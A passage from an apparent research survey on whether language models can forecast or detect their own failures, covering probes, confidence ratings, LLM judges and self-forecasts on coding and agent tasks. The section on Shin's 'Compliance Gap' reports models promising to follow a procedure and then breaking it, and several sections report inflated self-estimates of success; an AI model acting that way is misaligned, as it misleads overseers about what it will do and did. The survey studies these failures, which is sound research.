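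Senthil Kumar also tested whether the model's processing of the prompt affects these changes. For a prompt that passed in one mode and failed in the other, the test copied the passing run's processing of the prompt into the failing run, one component of one layer at a time. At least one of these substitutions restored success in 52% of the precision cases but only 31% of the planning cases. This suggests that reasoning itself matters more for word counts and similar constraints, which would make their outcomes harder to forecast from the prompt. But the comparison is uneven, because the planning cases had failed without thinking and the precision cases with it. Some borderline failures may also have become successes by chance, since the test tried 56 to 80 substitutions on each case.

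### Wrong answers that a probe missed

Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether a model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, but the probes' accuracy was close to guessing. This seems to conflict with the results on trivia and mathematics. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't detect an error if the model would need outside knowledge to recognize it.

This is too strong as a general claim. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reached 0.80 on TriviaQA using the main model from Ashok and May's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B, and a similar layer. A model's hidden state can show that it lacks the right answer.

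The format of the questions may explain some of the difference. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple choice because a model can guess correctly. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of a set of two-option questions and guesses on the rest. A probe that perfectly detected which answers it knew would have an AUROC of only 0.83, because half of the guesses would be correct. That is still far above chance, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. Many of the errors may also have been confident mistakes, in which the model's hidden states resemble those it has when it knows the answer.

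Whichever explanation is right, the negative result has limited relevance to format constraints. A model needs no outside facts to detect that it has written four bullet points instead of three. The difficulty is controlling the response, and Ashok and May's own probes predicted such failures with some success.

### The missing baseline for instruction following

No study of instruction following appears to compare a probe with a good text-only predictor on the same prompts. The closest is *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026), which includes a simple baseline for a related problem. Agarwal fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, and the prompts didn't mention the ban. Probes then used the hidden state before generation to predict which of the five ingredients the model would leave out of each of 100 new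 dishes.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common outcome over all ingredients | 65.0% |
| Most common outcome for each ingredient | 77.4% |
| Best probe | 83.8% |
| Asking the model which ingredients it would use | 87.8% |

The best probe seems to add almost 19 percentage points over the first baseline, but it adds only 6.4 over the second, which ignores the dish. At the eighth layer, the probes' accuracy exactly matched the second baseline for every ingredient, so they had apparently learned nothing about individual dishes. Nearly all of the best probe's gain came from soy sauce and sugar. That gain doesn't require hidden states, since the name of a dish already suggests whether it contains soy sauce.

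The result is only loosely related to obeying a ban, because the probes seem to have predicted the recipes of a model that mostly ignored it. That model left garlic out of only 19% of dishes, while the fine-tuned models avoided all five ingredients in about 90%. The experiment still shows how much the choice of baseline can change a probe's apparent value.

A study on IFEval or IFEval++ could test its probe against a series of increasingly strong predictors:

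- **Instruction type.** A table of pass rates, estimated only from the training prompts.
- **Type and settings.** Logistic regression on the type, the number and relation in a length limit, and how many constraints the prompt combines.
- **Words.** TF-IDF with the common words and numbers left in. Text-processing software often removes words such as "not", "at" and "most", as the preparation for *LLMs Encode Their Failures* did with common words, but "at most 400 words" and "at least 400 words" differ only in such a word.
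- **Meaning.** A classifier on embeddings from a separate model, with both a simple and a flexible version.
- **Another model's hidden states.** A probe on a different model of similar ability, trained to predict the first model's success.

The text-only predictors should all use the same training prompts and outcomes as the probe. The study should split the data by case and compute the AUROC within each instruction type as well as overall. It should also train one classifier on the text features and the hidden states together. If that classifier did no better than the text features alone, the hidden states would add nothing useful at that sample size. If it did better, but another model's hidden states worked equally well, the probe would be measuring how hard the prompt is for models in general. A service could then forecast a closed model's failures by running a small open model on the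 same prompt.

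## Scoring responses that already exist

In their uncertainty study, Heo, Xiong and colleagues gave a model prompts paired with finished responses, many of them written by other models. They measured how well the model's uncertainty separated responses that followed the instruction from responses that broke it. The study doesn't test forecasts, though researchers often cite it alongside work on them, and Dong and colleagues cite it in their IFEval++ paper.

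A model scoring a finished 340-word blog post can check it against a 400-word minimum without having to predict its length. A high AUROC in this test shows that a model can check responses, which it might do well even if it could not have predicted the failures. A low AUROC shows that it checks them badly, but its hidden states before generation could still contain information about its own failures. The test is even less relevant to forecasting when another model wrote the response, because the model rating the text did not plan it.

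### The methods

For verbalized confidence, the model rates the response from 0 to 9. P(true) replaces the rating with a true-or-false question about whether the response follows the instruction. The researcher doesn't use the model's answer itself, but the probability that the model gives to "true" as its next token. Some probability usually goes to other tokens, so there is also a normalized form:

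normalized p(true) = p(true) / (p(true) + p(false)).

The scores p(true) and normalized p(true) can rank responses differently. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.30 and "false" 0.10 for one response, p(true) is 0.30 and the normalized form is 0.75. If it gives them 0.45 and 0.50 for another response, p(true) is higher, at 0.45, but the normalized form is lower, at 0.47.

Three other methods use the probabilities of the response's own tokens. Response perplexity measures how predictable the tokens were on average. Sequence probability is the product of all their probabilities, so for a response of t tokens

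log(sequence probability) = −t · log(perplexity).

Token entropy uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have produced at each step. If p(v) is the probability of token v, the entropy of a step is −Σ p(v) log p(v), and the method averages this over the response. A step with two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a step where one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.06.

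The last method is a linear probe on the hidden states of a model that has processed the response as well as the prompt.

### Results on IFEval

On IFEval, with small open-weight models such as LLaMA2-chat-13B, Heo and colleagues got these results for three of the methods that need no training.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.50 to 0.53 |
| Response perplexity | 0.43 to 0.48 |
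| Sequence probability | up to 0.61 |

Verbalized confidence is close to guessing when models rate finished responses. Dong and colleagues got 0.52 and 0.55 when they asked two Qwen models for a forecast before they responded, so we see no sign that having a finished response makes the ratings more accurate, though the two studies used different models and prompts.

Ratings that cluster at the top of the scale may explain part of this. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.68 for models of about this size on ordinary test questions. Only the 3% to 13% of ratings below the ceiling helped separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model gets 40% of its answers wrong and gives 97% of all its answers the top rating, its AUROC is only 0.54 even when the remaining 3% are all wrong.

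The perplexity result is stranger, because an AUROC below 0.5 means that the failed responses tended to be slightly more predictable to the models than the successful ones. Prompt perplexity had an AUROC close to 0.5 in Dong and colleagues' experiment. Heo and colleagues traced much of the trouble on IFEval to how long the responses are, how well they are written and how obvious their errors are.

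### Longer responses fail more often

Failed responses tend to be longer. One likely reason is that many constraints apply to the whole text, so a longer response has more chances to break them. For example, if each sentence has a 10% chance of containing a comma, a five-sentence response has a 59% chance of avoiding commas, and a twenty-sentence response has a 12% chance.

Length also affects the uncertainty scores themselves. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on translation, summarization and mathematics, using 2,000 randomly chosen items from each dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, sequence probability indicated more uncertainty as responses got longer. Perplexity and token entropy indicated less, although both are averages meant to remove the effect of length. The later tokens of a long text are probably easier to predict because the model has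 more context.

For example, one response might have 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and another might have 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.55.

| | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | Response that looks more certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.00 | 1.82 | The longer one |
| Log sequence probability | −69 | −179 | The shorter one |

If the longer response in a pair is the one that failed, sequence probability ranks the pair correctly and perplexity ranks it wrongly. This would explain why the two methods fall on opposite sides of 0.5 on IFEval even though they use the same token probabilities. The difference in length wouldn't have to be large. If lengths were normally distributed and failures were 0.4 standard deviations longer on average, length alone would reach an AUROC of 0.61.

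Vashurin and colleagues propose a simple correction. They fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score u from the response's length,

û = α · length + β,

and use the difference u − û as the new score. But in some tasks length is related to real quality. Longer solutions to school mathematics problems were wrong more often, for instance, probably because harder problems need more steps. For such tasks they fit a second line, which predicts quality from length, and put that part of the trend back into the score.

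On IFEval the second line would depend on the instruction. Long responses are more likely to break "at most 400 words" and short ones to break "at least 400 words", so a single line for all prompts would average the two effects and be wrong for both. A correction would need a separate line for each type of instruction, and probably separate lines for upper and lower length limits.

A comparison with length alone would be easier. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) included length as a baseline when they tested eight uncertainty methods on question answering. Length was competitive when they marked answers by how closely the words or meaning matched a reference answer, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers. The matching methods tended to favour short answers, and so did some of the uncertainty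 methods, which made those uncertainty methods look better than they were.

Santilli and colleagues also prove that marking errors do less damage if they are unrelated to the uncertainty score. Such errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. For example, if a random 5% of the responses marked as passes really failed and a random 5% of those marked as failures really passed, a true AUROC of 0.75 would be measured as 0.725.

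IFEval's checking programs are not generally biased toward short answers, so most of the link between length and failure on IFEval is real. But that link is little evidence of whether the model can detect its own failures. If length alone matched sequence probability's 0.61 on IFEval, sequence probability would have added nothing beyond length.

### Good writing and obedience

Heo and colleagues also found that stated confidence rises with the quality of the writing. Well-written responses that broke the instruction got an average rating of 7.42, while poorly written responses that followed it got 7.00. The difference is small, but if the ratings measured instruction following, the second group would have scored higher.

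To see how much this could matter, suppose that every response gets the average rating for its kind. Suppose also that well-written responses that follow the instruction rate highest, followed by well-written ones that break it, poorly written ones that follow it, and poorly written ones that break it. A success then outranks a failure unless the success is poorly written and the failure is well written. If half of the successes and half of the failures are well written, this exception covers a quarter of the pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. If 80% of the failures are well written, it covers 40% of the pairs, and the AUROC drops to 0.60. Variation in real ratings would bring the AUROC even closer to 0.5.

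Heo and colleagues asked for an "overall score", which probably caused some of the confusion. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks of stated confidence use a single prompt template, although earlier work had found that the answers depend on how the question is worded. Repeating the test with a second template that asked only whether the response met the constraint would show how much of the confusion comes from the wording.

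A related problem can arise when a language model judges which responses are correct. Santilli and colleagues suggest that the judge and the model stating its confidence might both react to vocabulary or style, which would make stated confidence look more accurate than it is. IFEval avoids this by checking responses with a program, so a model scores worse if good writing sways its confidence.

### Blatant and subtle errors

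Some models break instructions more obviously than others. One model may ignore a list of required keywords, while another includes all but one of them. If each model rates its own responses, the first model's failures are easier to detect, so it may get a higher AUROC without being better at checking.

Heo and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark with two versions. The controlled version contains responses made to follow or break an instruction, and is designed to remove the differences that complicate the IFEval results. Some failures are blatant and others are subtle. For instance, if a résumé has to contain the words "skills" and "career", leaving out both would be a blatant failure, and leaving out only "career" would be a subtle one. The realistic version uses responses that models wrote in the ordinary way.

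| Responses | Probe | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant errors | 0.72 to 0.79 | 0.64 to 0.71 |
| Subtle errors | 0.51 to 0.58 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Natural responses | 0.61 to 0.72 | 0.48 to 0.53 |

The same kind of rating that was almost useless on IFEval does clearly better than guessing on blatant errors. So the models have some ability to detect that a response breaks an instruction, and the IFEval result partly reflects the mixture of responses in that test. The probe beats the rating on blatant errors by less than 0.1, and both are close to guessing on subtle errors.

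The natural responses are the most informative setting. If their failures were just a mixture of blatant and subtle ones, each method's AUROC should lie between its scores for the two kinds, because the AUROC for a mixture of failures is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts when the successes stay the same. The probe fits this pattern, and its range would correspond to somewhat more than half of the failures being blatant. Verbalized confidence doesn't, since most of its range lies below even the scores for subtle errors.

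Something else in the natural responses must therefore be distorting the ratings. Writing quality is a plausible cause, because it varies more in natural text than in responses made for a test. The probe may avoid this problem because its training labels depend only on whether the response followed the instruction, so it can learn to ignore features that don't help predict that.

But the probe may also have scored higher by recognizing the type of instruction, as it could on IFEval-simple. A score of 0.61 to 0.72 therefore doesn't establish that it can tell a good response from a bad one to the same prompt. The successes also differ between versions of the benchmark, so the comparison with a mixture is approximate.

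### Failing to avoid commas and noticing it

Heo and colleagues found that a model that often fails to follow an instruction can still be fairly good at detecting its failures. Their example is an instruction they describe as a ban on punctuation, though in IFEval it bans only commas. LLaMA2-chat-13B followed it 14% of the time, but the models' uncertainty separated successes from failures better than their poor compliance would suggest.

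An intuitive explanation is that a model has to override a strong tendency at every step to avoid commas, and one lapse is enough to fail. Checking for commas only requires it to find one in text it has already processed. Checking a word count is different because no single token in the finished text reveals an error.

The evidence is limited because a low pass rate leaves few successes to rank. A 14% pass rate on 50 responses, for example, would give seven successes, and the AUROC of a guessing predictor would have a standard error of about 0.12. Response length could also raise the AUROC, since short responses contain fewer commas and have a higher sequence probability. Comparing only responses of similar length would test this.

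### Newer models as judges

Nobody seems to have repeated Heo and colleagues' test on newer models, but researchers have tested newer models as judges of finished responses. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested whether four open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B, could tell whether an answer met a constraint. For each of 500 task-constraint pairs, other models were told to write one answer that satisfied the constraint and one that violated it. The judges were reliable, and all four were better at detecting violations than at confirming compliance. This test is close to the blatant-error setting, because a model told to violate a constraint usually does so plainly.

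Natural errors are harder to detect. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, collected 6,011 responses from 16 models to 842 instructions, which averaged 5.4 constraints each. They marked the responses with checking scripts where these existed and used trained annotators for the rest. All the responses to a given instruction came from one model, so writing quality and style vary less than they would between models.

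They report F1 scores for finding broken constraints. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged constraints that are broken and the share of broken constraints that are flagged. If 12 constraints are broken and a judge flags 10, 7 of them correctly, its F1 is 14/22, or 0.64. The last two rows below are approximate scores for judges that always give the same verdict, calculated from the 74.6% of constraints that the responses followed.

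| Judge | F1, broken constraints | F1, followed constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Always "broken" | 0.40 | 0 |
| Always "followed" | 0 | 0.85 |

Gemini-3-Pro comes close to the humans, and stronger models have appeared since. But the three small models are worse at finding violations than a judge that marks every constraint as violated. Two of them are the Qwen models from Dong and colleagues' experiment. It is hardly surprising that their stated confidence was of little use there, because a model that often misses violations in a finished text is unlikely to foresee them.

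F1 depends on where a judge draws the line between "followed" and "not followed", so a model that says "followed" too readily could score badly and still rank responses correctly. Wen and colleagues also tested ranking, using responses to the same instruction so that a judge couldn't do well just by knowing which instructions are hard. On Kendall's correlation, where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, humans scored 0.76, Gemini-3-Pro 0.61, Qwen3-8B 0.23, and the other two small models about 0.09. The small models also rank poorly, so a badly placed line doesn't fully explain their errors.

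The wording of the question mattered here too. Judges that gave a verdict on each constraint in a checklist did better than judges that compared whole responses. GLM-4.6's correlation was 0.42 with the checklist and 0.27 without it, and Qwen3-32B's was 0.29 and 0.13. This supports the suspicion that asking for an overall score understates how well self-report can work. However, the whole-response comparisons also used a different scoring procedure, so the checklist may not explain the entire gap.

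Reasoning before the verdict also helped. When Wen and colleagues turned off GLM-4.6's thinking mode, the correlation between its verdicts and the checklist fell from 0.42 to 0.28. Heo and colleagues' rating prompt demanded a single digit with no explanation, so the models could not write out a word count or keyword search before answering.

Judges did better on numerical and format constraints than on those about style or the social situation, so constraints like IFEval's are among the easier ones to check. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) also reports that a judge's overall score can hide large differences between types of constraint. Responses from stronger models were harder to judge, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the responses' higher and more uniform quality. As models improve, more of their remaining errors may be the subtle kind that Heo and colleagues' methods missed.

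### Stated confidence and p(true) on factual questions

Studies of factual questions tell us less about instruction following, because a model can check a response for commas but usually can't check a fact it doesn't already know. But they show that results for small, older models don't apply to every newer one. On 99 trivia questions, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model's stated confidence and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet's. For P(true), the AUROCs were 0.920 for the DeepSeek model and 0.959 for Sonnet. The DeepSeek model got only about nine questions wrong, so its figures are rough, but they are far above chance.

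On questions about tables, p(true) did much worse. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports scores of 0.51 to 0.61 for three models. For one of them, Gemini, p(true) scored 0.507 and stated confidence scored 0.812. The better method therefore depends on the model and the task, and a result for one method on IFEval shouldn't be generalized to all self-report.

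### Disagreement among several responses

Another approach is to sample several responses to the same prompt and measure how much they disagree. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models. For prompts with constraints, such as writing a sentence about the weather without any digits, a program checked whether each of five responses followed the constraint. The uncertainty score was the entropy of the five results, which is 0 if all agree, 0.50 if one differs and 0.67 if they split three to two. This score predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.963.

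That is the highest figure for constraints in any of these studies, but it comes from only 30 prompts, and GPT-4o satisfied the constraint on all of them. The test also makes prediction unusually easy. Arana and colleagues count a prompt as a success if most of its five responses pass, so counting the passes would identify every failure and give an AUROC of 1.0. Entropy does slightly worse because it doesn't show whether passes or failures were more common. Three passes out of five, which is a success, get the same score as two out of five, which is a failure, and five passes get the same score as five failures.

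## Models asked to forecast their own success

Users of a closed model can't train a probe on its hidden states, and they can't compute perplexity if the service withholds token probabilities. They can still ask the model whether it will succeed. On format constraints, the answers from two small Qwen models were barely better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.55. Most studies of such forecasts use programming tasks, where models often predict their own success somewhat better.

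### Short programming tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. Given a task, each model estimated its chance of solving it in a single attempt, from 0% to 100%. The same model wrote the code in a separate exchange.

In the forecasting prompt, Barkan and colleagues told the model not to solve the problem and warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The model had to reply with only a percentage. They also switched off the hidden reasoning of newer models, since a model that reasons first could solve the task before giving its forecast. The results therefore don't cover models that reason before they answer.

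Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. Among Llama and GPT models, forecasts did not tend to improve with general ability. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to have higher AUROCs, although most Claude models ranked tasks worse than several Llama and GPT models.

### Differences from format constraints

A model can often detect how difficult a programming task is from its text. BigCodeBench had 271 tasks that every model solved and 193 that every model failed, together about two fifths of the benchmark. Each task describes what the function should do and which libraries it should import, which gives the model some basis for a forecast.

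An instruction like "use no commas" gives a model much less information for predicting its own success than a programming problem does. The instruction is short and looks easy, but whether the model breaks it depends on the hundreds of tokens it goes on to write. Its training data also probably contains a lot of discussion about which programming problems are hard, and little about which wording rules language models tend to break.

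The experiments also used different prompts and models. Dong and colleagues asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Barkan and colleagues asked for a percentage, which makes ties less likely, and warned about the consequences of failure. They also tested larger models. Giving the same models the same forecasting prompt on IFEval++ would show how much of the difference in results comes from the tasks.

### Larger software tasks

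The advantage of programming tasks is less clear for longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. Before each attempt, a separate copy of the model estimated the chance of success. It could read the existing code and its history, but could not run or edit anything.

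| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | about 70% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | about 64% | 0.64 |

With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.50 to 0.75 for the GPT model and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude. Neither result is clearly better than guessing or than the 0.55 for format constraints.

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. All three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

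### Inflated averages and bunched answers

Earlier studies had already found that language models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) cite one of these studies, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which examined confidence stated after an answer. Khaitan and colleagues also found a large gap between confidence and accuracy when models made their forecasts before answering.

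Researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then stated a probability for each conjecture and tried to prove or disprove it. The researchers removed 13 conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, leaving 87. The average forecast was 62%, but the model settled only nine, or 10%.

| Stated chance | Conjectures | Settled |
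|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The probabilities were far too high, but the AUROC was 0.714. With only nine successes, the AUROC of random guesses would have a standard error of about 0.10, so 0.714 is about two standard errors above chance. Some of the settled conjectures were also closely linked, which weakens the evidence further. Even so, the forecasts could have helped a mathematician decide where to start. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70.

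With enough past outcomes, one can correct an inflated average like this by Platt scaling, which replaces the stated probability s with

p = sigmoid(a·s + b),

where a and b are numbers fitted to past successes and failures. The AUROC stays the same as long as a is positive.

Rescaling doesn't make a weak forecast more informative. When Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex judge finished code, its AUROC, which measures how well it told good code from bad, was 0.58. Platt scaling reduced the calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates) from 0.42 to 0.01 but did not improve the AUROC.

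Rescaling also can't separate tasks that received the same forecast. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 99%, so they can't have varied much, and at most about 2% of tasks could have received 50% or less. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent using greedy decoding gave a forecast of exactly 0.50 at the first step of every task in a 64-task test. The agent succeeded on about 20% of tasks in the main evaluation, so changing every 0.50 to 0.20 would remove most of the overconfidence but still give every task the same forecast.

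A user could try to break the ties by asking several times with random sampling and averaging the answers. If the model is more likely to give a low number for hard tasks, those tasks will have lower averages. This method takes several calls per prompt, and it won't help if the chance of a low number is unrelated to difficulty.

### Small and large models on terminal tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to forecast their success on tasks done through a computer's command line, such as configuring a system or repairing a program. The model saw only the task description and replied with a probability of success between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged five sampled forecasts per task. To measure actual success, they ran each model 32 times on every task.

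The study compared GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, with two nine-billion-parameter models on two benchmarks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. The average forecasts below are the success rates plus the reported gaps.

| Benchmark and model | Success rate | Average forecast | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite, GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 |
| TBLite, Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 |
| TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 |
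| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% | 24 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% | 41 |

Suvarna and colleagues conclude that small models are more overconfident, but on TBLite the small models' forecasts were slightly lower than GLM-5.2's. The gap between their forecasts and their success rates was larger because they solved far fewer tasks. On the harder benchmark, the forecasts fell almost as much as the success rates, so they reflected some difference in difficulty.

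It is less clear whether they separated easy from hard tasks within a benchmark, because Suvarna and colleagues don't report AUROCs. They do report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure), so lower is better. A forecaster that always gives the model's overall success rate r scores r(1 − r).

| Model on TBLite | Brier score | Score from always giving the overall success rate |
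|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.40 | 0.24 |

All three models would have had better Brier scores if they had always forecast their actual success rate. Their forecasts could still be useful for ranking, since forecasts that are too high on average worsen the Brier score even if the ranking is good.

Forecasts for individual tasks were sometimes accurate and sometimes far off. On mlflow-register, Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chance of success at 18% and solved the task once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and solved it 29 times. On token-auth-websocket, both models estimated 88%, but GLM-5.2 solved it 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

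### Forecasts during and after the work

If models forecast badly because they lack information about the task, their forecasts should improve once they start work. Barkan and colleagues tested this with ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software repairs. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After each call it estimated its chance of success, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

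All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The final estimate had a significantly higher AUROC than the first for only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI. The Sonnet models' AUROCs rose early because their confidence grew quickly on tasks they would solve. Later, their confidence also grew on tasks they would fail, and their AUROCs fell below their starting values. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

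Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite change in confidence, but it was no more informative. At three points, they showed the work so far to a separate copy of the model. Its confidence fell on 71% of tasks for GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% for Claude Opus 4.5, but by similar amounts whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Confidence also fell in *Last Step Matters* (2026), another study of long tasks, but remained far too high. It averaged 77% halfway through, when the actual success rate was 31%, and 65% at the end.

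Seeing the finished code can make a forecast worse. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the model gave a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of an internal setting. After reading the finished code, which looked plausible, it gave 82%, but the code failed. For all three models, AUROCs were slightly higher before the attempt than after it, though the differences could be due to chance.

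Asking the model to look for bugs before judging the code reduced overconfidence. For the GPT model, it lowered confidence about equally on good and bad code, so rescaling the scores would have had the same effect. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered confidence more on bad code, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. These gains could be due to chance, but they suggest that changing the question can sometimes get more information from a model.

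### Showing models their past failures

Models might also forecast better if they could see their own past results. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and chose whether to accept. If it accepted, it earned $1 for succeeding and lost $1 for failing. All earlier contracts and results stayed in the prompt, and the instructions told the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

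Half of the contracts used tasks that all the models had solved in earlier tests, and half used tasks that all of them had failed. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, and a model that forecast perfectly would average 50 cents per contract. The researchers ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

Even after repeated failures, every model's average forecast stayed above 50%. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profit remained close to zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose, though its AUROC did not. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, mostly by accepting fewer contracts.

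A model can earn more without ranking tasks any better by making better use of the ranking it already has. Suppose its forecasts have an AUROC of 0.70, with normally distributed scores of equal variance for solvable and unsolvable tasks. If it accepts every task, it earns nothing. If it accepts only the half with the highest scores, it accepts about 64% of the solvable tasks and 36% of the unsolvable ones, and earns about 14 cents per contract. Past failures seem to have helped mainly by raising the standard for accepting a contract, which has much the same effect as rescaling.

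This may underestimate how much a record of past attempts could help with instruction following. A model shown that it usually broke "use no commas" but nearly always produced valid JSON could lower its forecast for the comma instruction alone. Because pass rates differ so much between instruction types, that would improve the ranking too. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Promises to follow a procedure

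When a model replies "Yes, I will read each file individually", it is in effect forecasting its own compliance. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared such promises with logs of what the models did. The measure is

compliance gap = share of sessions with a promise − share of sessions that comply.

If a promise counts as a forecast of 100%, this is the same as overconfidence, the average forecast minus the actual success rate.

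In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files and could read them all at once with a batch tool. Shin ran ten sessions for each combination of model and request wording. The table shows how often the models used the required procedure.

| Model | Batch reading forbidden | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
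| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 70% | 60% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% | 0% |

Shin emphasizes the default condition, where models promised to comply in at least 90% of replies but never did. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed and then used the batch tool in all ten of its sessions. But Shin describes the default request as "check these files". If the prompt didn't also spell out the procedure, a model that used the batch tool broke no explicit instruction. The sessions that forbade batch reading are better evidence, and in those, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time.

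For other procedures, compliance averaged 97% when models had to record a reason for each decision, 63% when they had to report on each file before opening the next, 20% when they had to compare three sources individually, and 4% when they had to mask personal data before analysing it. Assuming each procedure had the same number of sessions, these four rates and the 0% for reading files one by one would predict compliance with an AUROC of about 0.94. The models' promises would not help to predict compliance if they were identical in every session.

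Removing the tools that allowed shortcuts raised compliance with the file-reading procedure from 0% to about 75%. A forecaster could take the available tools into account, since they are known before the model starts.

Shin argues that the gap is inevitable when training rewards what a model writes and ignores what it does. The proof shows that two models can earn the same reward and behave differently, but it doesn't show that training must produce the one whose behavior doesn't match what it said it would do. The experiment also didn't ask for probabilities. A model that answers "yes" to every request might still give a lower probability for procedures it rarely follows.

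### Results on newer models

Forecasts made before an attempt show little sign of having become reliable. In August 2026, Khaitan and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, one of the newest models with published results of this kind, and found that its average forecast was about six times its success rate. The tasks were far harder than those in the earlier studies, so the gap isn't evidence that models have become better or worse at forecasting. No comparable results on format constraints have appeared in late 2026.

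Confidence ratings for answers a model has already given seem to have improved more, at least for Claude. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the Brier score fell from 0.191 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.149 for Opus 4.5 and 0.103 for Opus 4.6, close to a human tester's 0.105. Accuracy rose only from 67% to 76%. If each model had always given its overall accuracy as its confidence, the Brier score would have been 0.220 for Opus 4.1 and 0.182 for Opus 4.6, so most of the improvement came from better confidence ratings.

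The trend may not have continued. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5 describes a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. *AgentTime* (2026) had models estimate the scores of their own finished programming projects. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated theirs by an average of 20 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated, but Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. On a project based on the PHP programming language, however, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each estimated a score of around 70%, and the actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

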